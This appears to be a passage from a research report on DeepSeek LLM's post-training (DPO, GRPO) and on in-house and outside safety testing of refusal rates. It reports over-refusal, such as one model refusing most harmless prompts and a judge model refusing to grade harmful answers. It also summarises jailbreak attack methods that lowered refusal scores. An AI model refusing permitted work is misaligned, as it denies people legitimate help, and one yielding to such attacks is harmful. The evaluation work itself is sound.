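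Lai and colleagues attribute this to the tokens shared by the two answers in a pair. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including the good parts. When they gave the shared tokens less weight, repetition fell to 0.33%.

Answer length is another possible cause of the repetition. The preferred answers in their training set averaged 16 characters and the rejected ones 13, so the model may have learned to continue generating text. SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, also kept repetition low, at 0.36%, which fits this explanation.

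*One Byte, One Token* gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. It converted a 27B Qwen model to read and write single bytes. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the model wrote 61,600 answers, of which 11.9% were very repetitive or ran into the length limit. DPO on 4,460 pairs, with the most repetitive answers as the rejected ones, reduced that share to 7.7%. It also lowered the model's score on 300 GSM8K problems from 97.7% to 80.7% and tripled the average length of its output.

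The team then fine-tuned the model on its own clean answers before running DPO, and the GSM8K score recovered to 92.7%. This suggests that the order of the stages matters, but the second attempt also used more pairs (7,004), so the extra fine-tuning may not explain the whole recovery. DPO worked poorly with very small sets. After training on 218 pairs, the model favored the right answer in only 37.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, and repetition increased.

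In a third round, bad answers fell to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. Of 252 answers that included reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. For logic problems, the team had preferred the correct answer with the shortest reasoning, which rewarded the model for reasoning less. The team later changed the rule to make the two answers in each pair as alike as possible apart from the fault.

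These results are compatible, because DPO teaches a model whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. At Sunline, the pairs targeted repetition. The pairs in the therapy dialogues targeted sycophancy and did not discourage the model from going on too long. The byte model's pairs targeted repetition, but their preferred and rejected answers also differed in length and amount of reasoning, and the model learned those differences too.

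DPO therefore does not always reduce repetition, and pairs collected for another purpose can make it worse. Its effect on repetition in DeepSeek LLM would depend on the preference pairs, which DeepSeek has not released. Training did not completely remove repetition from the released models.

### What DeepSeek and others did next

DeepSeek kept SFT in its later models but replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, mainly group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong,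 their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company used GRPO in its 2026 models. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each expert goes through SFT on examples from its field, then GRPO with reward models built around that field's own criteria for success. The stated aim of the GRPO stage is to bring the expert's behavior closer to what its field requires. The paper doesn't compare GRPO directly with DPO, but its argument for reinforcement learning points to a real limit of the older recipe, since standard DPO gives the model no feedback on new attempts at a problem.

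DeepSeek combines the experts through on-policy distillation. A single model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the experts assign to them. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence like the penalty in RLHF, but with an expert model in place of the reference model.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the report on a model DeepSeek released in September 2026, describes the same sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation. It calls this "the standard paradigm" and says post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation". The changes were in the data, and automated systems produced tasks and environments for the model to practice in. The newest model on DeepSeek's release list is an update from 17 October 2026. DeepSeek said the update completed tasks faster and gave shorter outputs than the previous version, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated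 AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

Meta, by contrast, took up DPO after DeepSeek did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes preference pairs that Meta built for reward models and DPO when it trained Llama 3 to work with images. Some came from human annotators, who could also correct the answer they preferred. For others, a language model created the rejected answers by inserting errors into good ones. Meta also reused answers discarded during rejection sampling, which gave it examples of its own model's mistakes.

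In 2025 and 2026, smaller teams still used SFT followed by DPO to adapt existing models to particular purposes. Lai and colleagues used it for therapy dialogues, and *One Byte, One Token* reports trying it on its byte model and later deleting the resulting weights. Wang and colleagues added DPO to a model already in service at Sunline. Much of the appeal for such teams is that the method needs little compute. Sunline's training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours per task.

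## The in-house safety test and outside checks

DeepSeek tested the safety of its chat model with about 2,400 questions of its own, which it sorted into categories and subcategories of harm. Outside researchers later ran larger safety tests on the public 67B chat model and on some of DeepSeek's newer models.

### What a harm taxonomy adds

With a taxonomy of harms, readers can check a list for gaps in a safety test instead of going through all its questions to find out what it covers. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew up a taxonomy from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, with 314 narrow categories grouped into 45 broader ones, and checked which of the 45 were covered by each of three existing tests. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None of the three had questions about automated decisions on people, such as who gets a loan, although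 rules in the EU, the United States and China all treat these as a risk.

A taxonomy also allows a separate score for each category. Claude 3 Sonnet was one of the two models that refused most often in Zeng and colleagues' own test. It declined 89% of risky requests overall but only 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people. Within that category, it declined over 90% of requests to decide who should get insurance, but under 20% of those about housing or jobs.

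To judge a score, readers also need to know the questions, the rule for grading answers, who applied it, and whether the developer had trained the model on similar questions. The size of DeepSeek's set and the existence of a taxonomy don't provide this information. Overlap with training data is a particular risk for an in-house test. If a company uses one list of harms to write both its safety training examples and its test questions, they will be similar, and the model will probably do better on the test than on harmful requests from people outside the company. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek used one list for both.

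### How precise is a score from 2,400 questions?

Any test covers only a sample of the harmful requests that people could make. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is safe, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 95% of the 2,400 answers were safe (an assumption, not DeepSeek's result), the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way. For a single category with 50 questions, it would be about 6 points.

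Adding 6 points to 95% gives more than 100%, so the formula is too crude for small categories with high scores. The Wilson interval is a common alternative that handles them better. If 48 of 50 answers are safe, the interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. Even 50 safe answers out of 50 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, so category scores from a test of this size can reveal only large weaknesses.

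Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Zeng and colleagues started with 1,873 basic requests and reached 5,694 by having GPT-4o rephrase them in uncommon dialects or add appeals to authority. A model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. At a refusal rate of 50%, the margin would be 1.3 points for 5,694 unrelated requests, but 2.3 points for 1,873.

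Grading mistakes add further error. If 94% of answers are really safe and the graders wrongly pass one in five of the unsafe ones, the score is 95.2%. That 1.2-point error is larger than the sampling error of 0.9 points, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it.

### Outside tests of the 67B chat model

AIR-Bench 2024, the test that Zeng and colleagues built on their taxonomy, is more than twice the size of DeepSeek's set. The company policies behind it include DeepSeek's user agreement, its platform terms and the license for DeepSeek LLM, so the test partly measures the model against its own developer's rules. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to help write the requests. The public 67B weights date from November 2023, so DeepSeek can't have trained them on this test.

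GPT-4o also graded the answers, with separate instructions for each category. An answer scored 0 if it gave detailed help, even with an ethical warning; 0.5 if it was ambiguous or avoided the request without refusing; and 1 if it refused. The refusal rate is the share of answers that scored 1. Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human ones and found a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.86. If chance alone produced agreement on half the answers, a kappa of 0.86 would mean agreement on 93%.

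The 22 models in the study refused between 15% and 89% of the requests, and DeepSeek's rate was somewhere between those extremes. Stanford NLP (2024) hosts the files from the 67B model's July 2024 run, including its answers and statistics for each request, so anyone can calculate the exact rate, overall and by category.

Later in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined five existing tests into *HELM Safety* and ran it on 24 models, including DeepSeek's 67B chat model.

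| Test | Size | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Social bias, through multiple-choice questions |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Short and obviously harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Harmful requests such as help with deception or harassment |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attacks | Attempts by testers to draw out harmful answers |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful ones |

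XSTest is an important addition because a model could get a perfect refusal rate on AIR-Bench by refusing everything. One harmless XSTest prompt asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a piece of software, and a model that refuses to answer loses points. The HELM Safety announcement gives no scores for the DeepSeek model, but Stanford NLP has also posted the files from an XSTest run of the model in September 2024.

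A results file posted on Hugging Face in 2024 gives the same model an accuracy of 76.8% on a Chinese-language test, compared with 62.9% for Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a model of similar size from Alibaba. The column headings suggest the task was to label texts as safe or unsafe. If so, the DeepSeek model caught 84% of the unsafe texts but wrongly flagged about 31% of the safe ones. Labeling texts is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, since a model may label a request as unsafe and still answer it.

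### Why in-house and outside scores can differ

The choice of questions alone can greatly change a score. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) compares published results from several safety tests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for three chat models compared in the previous section and for Vicuna, another open model of the time.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
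| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 12.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32.3 | 19.8 | 54.1 | |
| Mixtral Instruct | 55.9 | 47.3 | 23.9 | 1.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 87.5 | 65.8 | | 22.1 |

Mixtral looks nearly harmless on ALERT but quite unsafe on SORRY-Bench. The models' ranking also changes between tests. Vicuna is safer than Mixtral on two of them but much less safe on SALAD-Bench. Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on general-purpose preference pairs, did worst on all three tests that included it, so this training is evidently not enough to make a model refuse harmful requests.

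Tests with the same name can also differ. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each harmful request to the model directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to it and uses a different model to grade the answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated text designed to get around refusals, the scores of nine models fell by 26% on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 0.63 to 0.28, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped only from 0.98 to 0.88. A high score on plain questions, in-house or not, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists someone determined to misuse it.

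The original XSTest study used two human graders as well as GPT-4 and sorted answers into four levels, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. HELM used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and averaged their scores. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it graded only 73% of one especially harmful set of answers, mostly because it refused to grade the rest. Dropping the ungraded answers could remove the worst ones and make a model look safer than it is.

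Safety scores can also differ depending on whether a test requires a safe answer to be a refusal. If someone asks about a medical problem and the model gives careful general information and recommends seeing a doctor, many graders would call the answer safe, but it may not count as a refusal under AIR-Bench's rule. Every model in the study refused few requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance, and even the Claude 3 models refused less than 20%. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a gap in safety, though they acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. An in-house test that accepts careful answers would give the same model a higher score.

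Developers and outsiders may also disagree about what counts as harm. Twelve of AIR-Bench's 314 categories come only from Chinese regulations, among them subverting state power and inciting unlawful demonstrations. These twelve make up 23% of the categories under societal risks. A Chinese company may have a legal reason to train its model to refuse such requests, while many readers elsewhere would see some refusals as censorship.

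AIR-Bench and the HELM tests are in English, but DeepSeek's model also serves Chinese users, and refusals learned in one language may not carry over fully to the other.

Finally, the in-house and outside tests may have used different models. Outside researchers had only the public weights, which may not have gone through DPO. If DeepSeek tested a version that had been through DPO, the scores could differ even with identical questions and graders.

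### Later DeepSeek models

On a Chinese-language safety test, two later DeepSeek models refused risky questions less often than an older, much smaller model from Alibaba. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared 12 models in 17 risk categories. DeepSeek-V3 refused 59.8% of the risky questions, R1 about 67.6% and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B-Chat about 77.7%. The gap was wider for questions involving discrimination, of which V3 refused 23.9%, R1 32.0% and the Qwen model about 59.7%. Being trained by a Chinese company on plenty of Chinese text therefore didn't guarantee that a model would have a high refusal rate in Chinese.

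R1's English results depend heavily on the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists AIR-Bench scores from November 2025. R1 scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.90 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4. On HELM Safety, however, R1 scored 0.87, according to a second list from the institute. It scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on four of the five HELM Safety tests but 0.47 on HarmBench, close to its AIR-Bench score. A high HELM Safety average can therefore hide a serious weakness in refusing harmful requests. R1's 0.95 on XSTest suggests that it rarely refused harmless ones.

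The AIR-Bench average also depends on how the four risk groups are weighted. R1 scored 0.28 on system and operational risks, 0.54 on content safety, 0.51 on societal risks and 0.59 on legal and rights-related risks. The published average of 0.48 weights the groups equally, although they contain 38, 79, 52 and 145 categories respectively. Weighting each group by its number of categories would give about 0.53.

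*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. R1 refused none of them in the standard wording, but refused between 4.4% and 31.1% in four other framings of the same material. Amazon's Nova Pro varied even more, from 0% in some framings to 86.7% in another. Each figure comes from 180 answers, which gives the Wilson interval for R1's zero an upper limit of 2.1%. But the 180 seem to be five answers to each of 36 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. With 36 independent answers, the upper limit would be 9.6%.

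A refusal rate of zero isn't entirely bad here, because some of the prompts were harmless. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of prompts in the standard wording, including 91.7% of the harmless ones. The leaderboard on Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* site therefore ranks models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on clearly dangerous prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Grok 4.20 therefore has a J of at least 0.92, and Kimi K2.6 has one of at most 0.09.

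These results are weak evidence about DPO in the 67B chat model, since DeepSeek had moved to reinforcement learning by the time it trained R1. They may not describe its current models well either, because R1 came out in January 2025 and DeepSeek has since released its V4 series. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests of responsible AI are becoming more common but aren't keeping up with advances and deployments.
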